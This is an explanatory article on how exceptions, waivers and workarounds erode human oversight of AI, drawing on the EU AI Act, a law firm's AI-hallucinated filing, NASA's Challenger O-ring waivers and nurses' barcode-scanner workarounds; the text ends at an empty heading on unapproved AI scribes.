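# How exceptions and workarounds weaken human oversight of AI

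## Oversight, exceptions and workarounds

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Companies, hospitals and government agencies write rules for it, then exempt some people, systems or situations from them. They make some exceptions openly, in signed documents, and others happen because a manager ignores a violation. Researchers have studied such departures from rules for decades in spaceflight, medicine and office software. With AI, the worry is how much human control remains once enough of them accumulate.

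In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to finish two training modules before using AI tools, and its office manual told them that they "must independently check all answers, case citations" and other AI output. On 9 April, the firm filed an emergency motion containing citations that an AI tool had made up. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) identifies the case as the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Lawyers from an opposing firm found the mistakes, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Andrew Dietderich, a partner, apologised to the judge in a letter, which the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces in *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026). He wrote that the firm's people had not followed its AI policy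 and that a separate review of legal citations had also missed the errors. According to the letter, the firm tracks who has completed the training, but Dietderich mentions no comparable record of who has checked the AI output.

### What oversight consists of

Organisations usually combine several forms of oversight. A person may have to approve an output before it takes effect, as a lawyer should before filing a citation. Someone may watch the running system for odd behaviour. Someone may have the power to stop it or reject its results. Someone may also review its actions afterwards, which works only if records exist. Approval in advance delays every action, so busy people probably have the most reason to skip it.

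The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes parts of this a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider, the company that brings the system to market, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse a result, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

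Article 14 requires approval before action only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, the law exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from this check where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these settings can do a person serious harm.

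Organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, suspend a system when they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers for countering automation bias as asymmetric. In practice, a provider can supply a stop button and a warning about over-reliance, but it is not present when an overseer decides whether to look closely.

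As of December 2026, none of these duties is binding yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product law. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

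The same amendment exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but the exemption has no end date for systems with private users.

### Kinds of departure

An exception is permission, formal or tacit, not to follow a rule that would otherwise apply. The most formal kind is the waiver, a written exception from an official with the authority to grant it. NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010), its standard on relief from safety rules, includes a "fleet" waiver, which covers every product or situation with the same design or operation. The standard's example is all rockets of one Delta II model. A fleet waiver is a standing permission because someone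 approves it once and it covers all later actions of the same kind.

A workaround, unlike an exception, starts with the person doing the work. In *Theory of Workarounds*, Alter (2014) defines it broadly as a goal-driven change to an existing way of working that gets past an obstacle, such as a broken machine or a management rule. The workarounds that matter for oversight avoid a required step, usually without leaving a record. Alter excludes mistakes and inattention, so forgetting a rule doesn't count as a workaround. Nobody outside Sullivan & Cromwell can tell whether its lawyers worked around the checking rule or forgot it, because Dietderich gave no reason in the letter.

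Shadow AI is AI that people use for work without their organisation's approval or knowledge, such as a private chatbot account into which an employee pastes a client's letter. It resembles the older "shadow systems" that Alter describes, which are private spreadsheets, databases and paper records that employees keep because the official software does not do what they need. Research on workarounds and unofficial technology picked up from about 2005, according to *A chronology of definitions*, long before chatbots made unofficial tools more capable and easier to get.

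Reclassification moves a system into a category that a rule does not cover, while leaving the rule itself unchanged. For example, a system can count as high-risk under the AI Act if it is a "safety component" of a product, and the European Union narrowed that term in the Digital Omnibus. A system whose sole purpose is something such as user assistance, service efficiency or convenience no longer counts as having a safety function, and the provider determines the purpose. The legislators argued that the old definition covered systems whose risks did not justify it, and they may well be right. But a company that describes its product as a convenience feature may then owe no oversight under Article 14, even though nobody has granted it an exception.

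These departures differ along two scales: whether anyone approved the departure, and whether anyone recorded it. Both are matters of degree.

| Departure | Did anyone approve it? | Did anyone record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Yes, an official with authority over the rule | Yes, in writing and usually with reasons |
| Standing permission | Once, for all later cases | The original grant, but often not each use |
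| Reclassification | Someone approved the new category, which is not quite the same as approving a departure | The category appears in the files, the departure does not |
| Tolerated workaround | Tacitly, by a manager who knows | Rarely |
| Hidden workaround | No | No, or the record is false |
| Shadow AI | No, or only an immediate boss | Usually not by the organisation |

Workarounds can create false records that mislead supervisors. Alter cites research on call centres that sell insurance, where the software required operators to fill in every field about a customer before it would show a price, because the designers wanted complete data. Operators who needed a quick quote typed in dummy data. A supervisor who later opened those files would see full compliance. A blank form would be more useful, because the supervisor could at least see that something was missing.

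The two scales can also differ in the opposite direction, as when a computer log fully records the steps that staff skipped, but nobody agreed to skipping them or read the log.

### What it means to own an exception

An exception has an owner when a named person must justify it, monitor its effects and end it. The owner's reasons for the exception must still hold today, not just when it was granted. The owner must also find out what happens while the normal safeguard is off, and whether any compensating control (a temporary substitute safeguard) works. Ending the exception is the duty people most easily forget, and an exception with no expiry date stays open until someone acts. Many exceptions therefore have an expiry date, on which they lapse unless someone renews them.

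NASA's standard separates approving an exception from taking responsibility for its risk, two steps that other organisations tend to combine. "Approval" is the safety authority's decision that a request fits within NASA policy. "Acceptance" is a manager's agreement to the changed level of risk, which also makes that manager responsible for the consequences. A request is complete only when both have happened. In a handbook on its software rules, NASA also tells people who request a waiver to document the risks and any mitigating measures, so that the authority can see what risk the project is taking on. If an organisation requires only approval, nobody is responsible for the consequences of the exceptions it grants.

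Time can have the same effect even when an exception was properly documented. Suppose the head of radiology at a hospital gives one department valid written permission to act on an AI tool's reading of scans without the usual second reader for as long as a staff shortage lasts. A year later, the head has left and the department has filled its vacancies, but the second reader has not come back. This is an unowned exception, meaning that it continues although nobody is responsible for deciding whether it should.

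Most workarounds have no owner from the start. A manager who tolerates one could in principle take on all three duties, but would then have to admit that the workaround exists.

### Why rules need exceptions

Organisations need to allow some departures from their rules, because the people who write a rule cannot foresee every case it will apply to. NASA's standard allows a real-time waiver when an operation has an unforeseen need that staff must meet at once. Without it, staff would have to choose between breaking the rules and abandoning the operation. The AI Act also contains exceptions, including some for emergencies.

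Sometimes people work around a rule because it keeps them from doing their jobs. Alter retells the case of an international hotel chain that limited its employees' email attachments to 2 or 4 megabytes and blocked social networks, although its sales and marketing staff needed both to reach customers. Hotel staff quietly connected to the much faster guest network. One marketing manager paid personally for a private connection, with the tacit support of the immediate boss and the hotel's general manager. Everyone involved wanted the hotel to do well. A stricter ban would probably have led staff to hide their workarounds better, because they would still have needed to send large files.

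*Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (2014) reports that most of the literature links workarounds to worse performance and only a few studies find gains. That balance may partly reflect which cases attract researchers. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, however, finds that where an organisation has suitable governance, a workaround can become official practice or lead to a redesign of the process that made it necessary. For that to happen, colleagues have to see the workaround or hear about it, but organisations rarely acknowledge workarounds.

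### The claim and what would test it

If exceptions are unavoidable and some are useful, a single exception proves little. The more serious worry, which evidence can test, is that departures from oversight rules accumulate, nobody sees the total, and the formal system no longer describes actual practice.

Signs of accumulation would include exceptions that remain in place after the reasons for them have gone, and renewals that nobody debated. An organisation has lost track of the total if it cannot say how many exceptions it has, or if a later count shows that its figure was far too low. The gap between system and practice is the hardest of these to establish, because it requires both a record that a check took place and an observation that it did not. *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds* (Röder et al., 2014) lists "facades of compliance" and loss of control among the outcomes that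 earlier studies reported. The call-centre forms are a small example of such a facade.

Several findings would count against the claim that exceptions and workarounds weaken human oversight. Exceptions might end on their expiry dates, or an organisation's register of exceptions might match what an inspector sees in practice. Workarounds might mostly lead to better rules. The skipped steps might also never have caught anything, in which case skipping them weakened oversight only on paper.

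A rival explanation for oversight failures is that people carry out the check and it fails anyway. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised study from November 2026 in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Even at the end, they did not reliably overrule the AI, and only 12.5% remarked unprompted that it had got worse. Some physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, which is a common proposal for keeping people independent. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the answer first. This was a laboratory task on one skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and AI systems at work seldom fail so abruptly. But no exception or workaround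 explains the result. If it carries over to ordinary work, some of the harm that people blame on skipped checks would have happened even if everyone had done them.

The Sullivan & Cromwell motion seems to contain both kinds of failure, a rule that people did not follow and a citation review that missed the errors. A departure followed by an accident therefore supports the claim only if there is some reason to think that the missing step would have made a difference.

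The choice of cases also biases the evidence. Departures from a standard usually become public after something has gone wrong, while exceptions that worked and ended on time get no news coverage. The most useful evidence therefore comes from organisations that recorded their departures before anyone knew the outcome. NASA did this in the years before the 1986 Challenger accident, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan drew on those records for her theory of the normalisation of deviance, the process by which a group comes to treat departures from its standard as acceptable.

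## NASA's waivers before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters because the rubber rings sealing it failed. NASA had known for more than four years that hot gas was damaging these rings. Its managers had rated and reviewed the danger and signed waivers for it.

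### How the damage became acceptable

Morton Thiokol, NASA's contractor, built each booster from steel segments and sealed the joints with pairs of O-rings, rubber rings little more than a quarter of an inch thick. Putty was supposed to keep the burning gas away from the rings, and the second ring in each pair was a backup for the first. According to the 1986 report of the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them. Under NASA's requirements of June 1977, most flight systems had to be "fail-safe", meaning that one failure must not prevent a successful end to the mission.

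Doubts about the backup ring began the same year. When engineers pressurised a booster case with water, the joint opened slightly instead of closing, which loosened the second ring's grip. Thiokol did not expect this to cause serious trouble, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote that "no change" to the design was unacceptable. In 1980 NASA nevertheless rated the joint "Criticality 1R", its label for a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle if its backup also failed. In the same entry, NASA stated that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum.

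The first damage in flight occurred in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. Gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion NASA ever found on a primary ring between booster segments. NASA reviewed each flight in several tiers, from the contractor up to headquarters, but nobody mentioned the erosion at the top-level review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

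After further tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not work, and on 17 December 1982 they changed the rating to Criticality 1. The Presidential Commission explained that any part that did not meet the fail-safe requirement got this rating and needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle flight. Two other NASA officials told investigators that its purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

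The new rating changed few people's minds about the backup. Glynn Lunney, a programme manager involved in approving the waiver, testified that he had still expected the backup to work most of the time. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall kept the old 1R rating long afterwards. The Commission mentions no expiry date for the waiver, whereas airlines that fly with broken equipment usually have a fixed time to repair it.

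In February 1984, gas eroded two more primary rings. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away would still seal. NASA's top-level review relied on that margin of about 5% when it approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more common. Technicians tested each assembled joint for leaks by pumping air between the rings, and they had raised the pressure so that the putty could not hide a faulty ring. But the air blew holes in the putty, and during launch the holes directed jets of hot gas at the ring. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a joint between segments, compared with more than half after the change. Thiokol and NASA knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure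 that each joint had really passed the test.

In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Soot got past primary rings in both boosters, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely, but called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". By the top-level review, Thiokol's 18-page analysis had shrunk to a single chart that didn't mention temperature. The chart cited the March 1984 review and listed "redundancy" as one reason to accept the risk, although NASA had officially stopped counting on the secondary ring two years before the launch.

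### The launch constraint and its six waivers

In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a joint near the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and had begun to erode the secondary ring too. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, placed a "launch constraint" on all later flights. The Presidential Commission found that he then waived it for each of the next six.

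Mulloy testified that a constraint required his team to bring the latest data to the pre-flight review and show that it still fell within their experience. He blamed the April damage on a leak check done at too low a pressure, which Marshall had since raised. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, was not convinced, and suggested that if the erosion model had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the joints between segments too.

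In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) writes that she first took these waivers for misconduct. She closely studied the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that NASA's rules allowed all of them. Commission members had used "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and that a manager had then allowed the exception. In her reading, a launch constraint guaranteed this extra review but was never an order to stop flying.

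She is right that the waivers were formal acts and that Mulloy had the authority to issue them. Two details in the Presidential Commission's report fit her reading less well. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Yet nozzle joints showed heat damage or signs of heating on five of the six flights made under the waivers. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report constraints to the shuttle programme's managers, and it didn't. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any briefing document for the pre-flight reviews.

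There was no record of a waiver for Challenger's last flight. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, drafted the request to close the O-ring problem while he was still working on a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request, but that staff had already entered it in the tracking system by mistake. Five days before the launch, they marked the problem as closed.

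### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. They took that figure from the January 1985 flight, which was the coldest so far and had some of the worst O-ring damage. Even the people who wanted to stop the launch were now basing their limit on experience with damaged rings rather than on the earlier expectation that gas would never reach them.

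George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 launches under the existing ones. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. According to Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against launching, a senior vice-president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour, Thiokol recommended launching.

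Lund told the Presidential Commission that the burden of proof had reversed. Marshall had always made Thiokol show that the booster was ready, but that evening Lund and his colleagues tried to prove that it would fail and could not.

They made this harder by comparing only the flights with damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found that the rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. These counts cover only the joints between segments.

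Four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of space flight at headquarters, testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections before the launch. Mulloy maintained that the issue should be handled at his level and that the launch needed no waiver. NASA had no launch rule for the temperature of the joint, so he may have been right about the waiver, in which case the riskiest of these decisions did not count as an exception.

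### The normalisation of deviance

Vaughan argues that NASA's staff gradually came to see the damage as normal. She reconstructed the decisions in order and found that the same five steps recurred from launch to launch. A flight produced a signal of danger, such as a burnt ring. Officials acknowledged the danger, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Vaughan writes that the first acceptance set a numerical standard, and that a safe return made it a precedent for the next decision.

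| Decision to fly | What people measured the risk against |
|---|---|
| March 1984, after erosion of two rings | A calculated maximum and a laboratory test |
| February 1985, after soot passed primary rings | The review of March 1984 |
| July 1985, after a primary nozzle ring failed to seal | Earlier experience, with the new damage put down to a faulty leak check |
| January 1986, in the cold | The coldest earlier flight (Thiokol) or 24 launches under the existing rules (Mulloy) |

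No one returned at any of these points to the original standard, under which any burnt ring was a failure. When a member of the Commission suggested to Mulloy that the limits had gone up as the damage did, he agreed. Most of the decisions had some engineering behind them, and engineers should revise their expectations when they get new data, but NASA made the mistake of relaxing its standard as well.

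Vaughan names three causes. The first is the sequence itself, which produced a shared belief that the damage was safe. The second is the "culture of production", her term for how engineers and managers took compromises between cost, schedule and safety for granted. One booster manager told her he spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive and an eroded ring cost little. She calls the third cause "structural secrecy". Information was lost as it moved up the hierarchy, and a day of argument and a thick pack of charts was reduced to two pages and ten minutes. Outside safety inspectors rarely visited and depended on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

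Her idea has spread well beyond spaceflight, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied it to AI agents.

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had hit the shuttle on every mission and that NASA had repeatedly called this an acceptable risk without a proper hazard analysis (Vaughan, 2006, *NASA Revisited*). While Columbia was in orbit, worried engineers asked for satellite pictures of the wing. Managers refused because they had concluded that the strike would only require repairs after landing.

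NASA had reclassified damage from foam even before the first shuttle flew. It expected some damage to the heat-resistant tiles, so it treated such damage as a maintenance matter and not as a threat to the flight. The booster project treated O-ring erosion in a similar way. After the Challenger accident, Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, discovered that the project did not count erosion as an anomaly, and so had not filed the anomaly reports that would have reached his office.

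In its August 2003 report, the board recommended an independent technical authority with sole power to grant waivers from technical standards and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA first gave this role to its chief engineer and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical authorities. Its 2010 standard, which separates approving a waiver from accepting the risk, is part of this later system. Under such a rule, Mulloy could not have imposed a constraint and then waived it six times on his own authority. The standard describes how NASA divided the power, but records of refused waivers would be better evidence that the division works.

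### How well the theory holds up

Knowing that the O-rings failed makes every early warning look clearer than it was. Vaughan accuses the Commission of this error. Of the 15 working engineers in the telephone conference, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify. It also read only the boosters' risk charts and took the words "acceptable risk" as a sign of recklessness, but Vaughan found the same words in charts for other parts of the shuttle. Before the accident, the signals were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by a repair and then several flights without damage.

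Her correction goes too far in places. She says that the Commission misrepresented Ray's 1977 report by claiming that he had called the design unacceptable. But the Commission quotes his words about "no change" in its chapter on the history of the joint, as she does. Ray also called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo, which his superior signed.

She also argues that the word "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's July 1985 memo was routine NASA vocabulary for the worst category of failure. Managers may have read it that way, but Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight and the launch pad with it, which does not sound like bureaucratic language.

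A bigger problem for the theory is that Vaughan studied Challenger because it exploded, and Columbia was also chosen because it was lost. More than 700 shuttle parts shared the O-rings' criticality category, and NASA flew with accepted risks throughout the programme. Most of those risks never destroyed a shuttle. We therefore can't tell from these two cases how often accepting a danger leads to disaster, though they can show how people came to accept it.

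Vaughan reports that the Columbia board's staff looked at other technical problems from the same years and found some for which NASA had halted launches until it had fixed them. NASA therefore did not normalise every problem, even under the same pressures, and a full theory would have to explain why it normalised some and not others. Part of the reason may be its early decision to treat tile damage as a maintenance issue.

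Columbia is also weaker confirmation of Vaughan's account than it first appears, because the accident board's analysis was not independent of her. Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, read her book two weeks after the accident and recommended its ideas to his colleagues, and Vaughan herself wrote a chapter of the board's report. However, in 1996 she had predicted another accident because budget pressure was returning and most of the leaders who had learned from Challenger had left. She gave no date and did not mention foam, but she made the prediction seven years before Columbia, so it did not rely on hindsight.

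The main rival account is that managers knowingly gambled because they were under pressure. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging and against their own engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, compared the earlier launches to Russian roulette, saying that each safe return persuaded NASA it could lower its standards a little.

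Vaughan replies that the records do not support this picture of reckless managers and cautious engineers. Until the night before the launch, both groups had agreed that the risk was acceptable, and the engineers who then objected had written the analyses that justified earlier flights. NASA was also willing to delay launches. It had put off Challenger's three times, and the same booster engineers had once caused a two-month delay. Vaughan does not deny the pressure, but argues that it shaped what everyone regarded as a normal compromise, so nobody had to decide to take a forbidden risk.

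She has the better case for the years up to 1985, because people who knowingly break rules seldom sign and file waivers. The night before the launch is harder to judge. Thiokol's engineers clearly recommended against launching, and their managers overruled them after NASA, the company's customer, objected.

When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly disputed her conclusions, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." The managers' agreement is weaker evidence than his objection, since her account clears them of misconduct. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson worked under the same pressures as the others, yet by Boisjoly's account they were the only two who kept arguing hard against the launch while Thiokol's staff conferred in Utah. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept pressing NASA for a delay after the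 telephone conference ended. But Boisjoly told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to decide, and he did not pursue the matter after Thiokol's managers had decided.

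## Nurses and barcode scanners in hospitals

NASA's managers signed for their exceptions, so investigators could later read what they had accepted and why, but nurses who work around a drug-safety check usually sign nothing. The hospital's computer may even record that they did the check.

### How the check works

In a hospital with barcode medication administration, a nurse scans one barcode on a drug's packaging and another on the patient's wristband before giving the drug. The software compares both with the doctor's order to check that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right. If something doesn't match, a sound or message warns the nurse, who can either correct the mistake or override the alert and enter a reason. Nurses can also override the system when a barcode won't scan, because some patients need a drug at once.

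The barcode check comes at a point where few other people could notice a mistake. *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008), a review of incident reports from Pennsylvania, cites research in which staff caught nearly half of all prescribing errors before they reached the patient, but only 2% of errors in giving the drug. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* reports that four systematic reviews suggest barcode systems may reduce errors such as giving the wrong drug or treating the wrong patient. But the results vary a lot, and the benefit may depend on how hospitals use the systems.

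### Fifteen ways around the scanner

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006, one in the Midwest and four in an East Coast group. They watched nurses on drug rounds, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings about the system and helped one hospital list everything that could go wrong with it. They also analysed a month of override records from the East Coast hospitals. Their observations revealed much that was not in those records, such as nurses muting the alarms to avoid disturbing patients.

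The researchers found 15 types of workaround. In seven of them, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In another, they recorded a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. In the remaining seven, they changed a step or added one. For example, a nurse with four packets of tablets might scan one packet four times, assuming all four were the same.

These workarounds had 31 probable causes, many of them mundane. Batteries died, computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan them. Short staffing and poor training were also causes, and some users trusted the technology so much that they stopped reading the drug's name and dose themselves.

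In one month of logs, nurses overrode the drug check for 10.3% of about 308,000 doses. They overrode the patient check on 4.2% of about 142,000 occasions when a patient received one or more drugs. These percentages are out of all doses and occasions, not just those that triggered an alert. An override often meant only that the scan had failed. For more than three-quarters of the drug-check overrides, staff reported a scanning failure without saying whether the barcode or the scanner had caused it. Three in five overrides of the patient check involved a missing or unreadable wristband.

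The check that nurses were skipping did catch mistakes when they used it. Over a later year at the four East Coast hospitals, 23,828 alerts, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans, apparently led staff to change what they were doing, for example by fetching a different drug.

### From a chewed wristband to the wrong patient

If a patient has chewed a wristband until the scanner can't read it, the nurse can override the check at every dose and enter a reason each time. Printing a spare copy of the barcode and sticking it to the doorframe is quicker and avoids waking the patient. Koppel and colleagues found such copies on doorframes, supply cupboards, carts, clipboards and scanners. Some nurses carried them on belt rings or wore several patients' codes on a sleeve.

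On the next round, the nurse scans a drug for patient A and then A's code from the belt ring. The software correctly finds that the drug matches A's order. But nobody has checked who is in the bed. If it is patient B, B gets A's drug and no alert sounds.

The record now shows two successful scans. The software registers a patient scan whenever it receives a valid number, and the number is the same whether it came from a wrist or a doorframe. Epic Research's *Improved barcode scanning for medication administration with mobile devices* calculates compliance as the number of patients scanned divided by the number who required a scan, so a ward that scanned doorframes all month could score 100%. A nurse who openly overrode the check would lower the score, even though the override leaves a reason that someone can look into.

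Staff can defeat the drug barcode in the same way. *Implement Strategies to Prevent Persistent Medication Errors and Hazards* (2024), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the United States, describes a fatal case. A patient needed Suprep, a drink that empties the bowel before an examination, but the nurse had a container of NaturaLyte, an acid concentrate for dialysis machines. The container would not scan, and after several attempts the nurse called the pharmacy. A pharmacist sent up a label with the barcode for Suprep without looking at the container. The nurse scanned the patient's armband and the new label, then gave the acid concentrate to the patient, who died the next morning.

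The failed scans were a correct warning, but the nurse and the pharmacist treated them as a technical fault. ISMP partly blames the lack of a procedure for drugs that will not scan, and recommends that hospitals set one up and decide who is responsible for monitoring barcode problems.

### Whether workarounds cause errors

Koppel and his colleagues did not measure harm or count how often each workaround occurred. A Dutch team came closer to measuring harm by sending observers on drug rounds in four hospitals. In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) found that the odds of an error were about three times as high when a nurse used a workaround.

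This does not prove that the workarounds caused the errors. A rushed nurse may be more likely both to skip a scan and to miss a dose. About 78% of the errors were doses that patients never received, which a scanner can do little to prevent because it checks the drug in the nurse's hand. Only 8% were drugs that nobody had ordered. The observers had agreed to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to.

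The same team looked for the causes in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020). Nurses used workarounds for 62.7% of the 5,793 doses, most often by not scanning at all. Workload was the strongest predictor. The odds of a workaround were more than five times as high with six or more patients per nurse as with five or fewer. The nurses' experience made no significant difference, so more training would probably help less than more staff.

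### The case for workarounds

Some safety researchers think it is a mistake to treat workarounds as failures at all. Their field, resilience engineering, studies how organisations keep working when conditions change. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) distinguishes "work-as-imagined", the job as procedures describe it, from "work-as-done", what people actually do. Procedures assume that equipment works and that their writers have foreseen every situation. These assumptions rarely hold in hospitals, which, unlike airlines, often can't postpone work until conditions improve.

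Staff therefore adjust their work constantly, and Hollnagel and colleagues argue that this is why care usually goes right. The same adjustments occasionally lead to harm, so a hospital that tries to eliminate them will also prevent many good outcomes. They imagine an emergency department where staff must read and apply a guideline of fifty or more pages for every patient with a headache or asthma, which would leave almost no time to treat anyone. In a set of slides, Hollnagel (2017) calls workarounds indispensable and, in most cases, beneficial.

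The barcode study partly supports this view. Koppel's team found no malicious workarounds and thought some rules could be inappropriate, such as having to wake a patient to scan a wristband before giving an intravenous drug. They doubted that more rules would help.

But the fact that things usually go right is weak evidence that nurses can safely skip a check meant to catch rare mistakes. With nearly four useful alerts per 1,000 scans, a nurse could skip the check about 250 times, on average, before missing one. Each uneventful round would make scanning a barcode on the doorframe seem safer, much as each safe shuttle return made burnt O-rings seem safer to NASA. Hollnagel and his co-authors accept that hospitals still need to look for failures, and recommend combining the two approaches.

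It seems more useful to judge each workaround by how it affects the barcode check. *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* (Lichtner and Dowding, 2022) separates workarounds that "nullify" the check from those that keep its purpose. If a wristband has come off, a nurse can ask for the patient's name and date of birth, confirm that the band matches, and then scan it. This breaks the rule but still identifies the patient. If the nurse instead scans a copy kept on a belt ring without asking, the nurse hasn't confirmed who the patient is.

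Lichtner and Dowding also point out that errors can get through even when nurses comply perfectly. If a doctor enters an order in the wrong patient's record, every scan will match, and the error may reach the patient unless a nurse thinks the drug looks wrong. Their paper is conceptual, so it does not estimate how many workarounds are harmless. A hospital could not count them from its logs either, because both nurses' scans would look the same. It would have to watch its staff or ask them.

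### Problems that nurses fix and do not report

Even a skilful workaround leaves the underlying problem in place unless someone reports it. In *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for good nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors and 166 were what they called problems, such as missing drugs or broken equipment.

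For 93% of the problems, nurses did only what they needed to continue caring for the patient. Only 7% of their responses drew anyone's attention to the cause, even though the researchers counted any behaviour that did so. One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit. Her patients had fresh beds, but the people responsible for the linen supply didn't learn of the shortage, and the other unit may have run short.

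Most of the nurses whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay to finish their work, so laziness does not explain their workarounds. Tucker and Edmondson blame a culture that prizes self-reliance, staffing that leaves no spare time, and managers who are seldom on the ward. Of the 12 nurses they interviewed, 70% believed that their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions alone. The researchers suggest that a hospital that wants to learn should value the "noisy complainer" who fixes the problem and tells the manager about it.

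But workarounds can persist even when staff report them. Koppel and his colleagues found that barcode workarounds were "neither rare nor secret": staff reported them, committees discussed them and suppliers knew of many. They say the workarounds stayed hidden in plain sight partly because oversight of the scanners was spread across many departments.

One group of hospitals replaced the batteries in all its machines, and changes to software and policies reduced several of the workarounds. But the old causes have persisted elsewhere. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of qualitative studies, lists unusable barcodes and wristbands, poor network connections and interruptions.

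### Unapproved AI scribes

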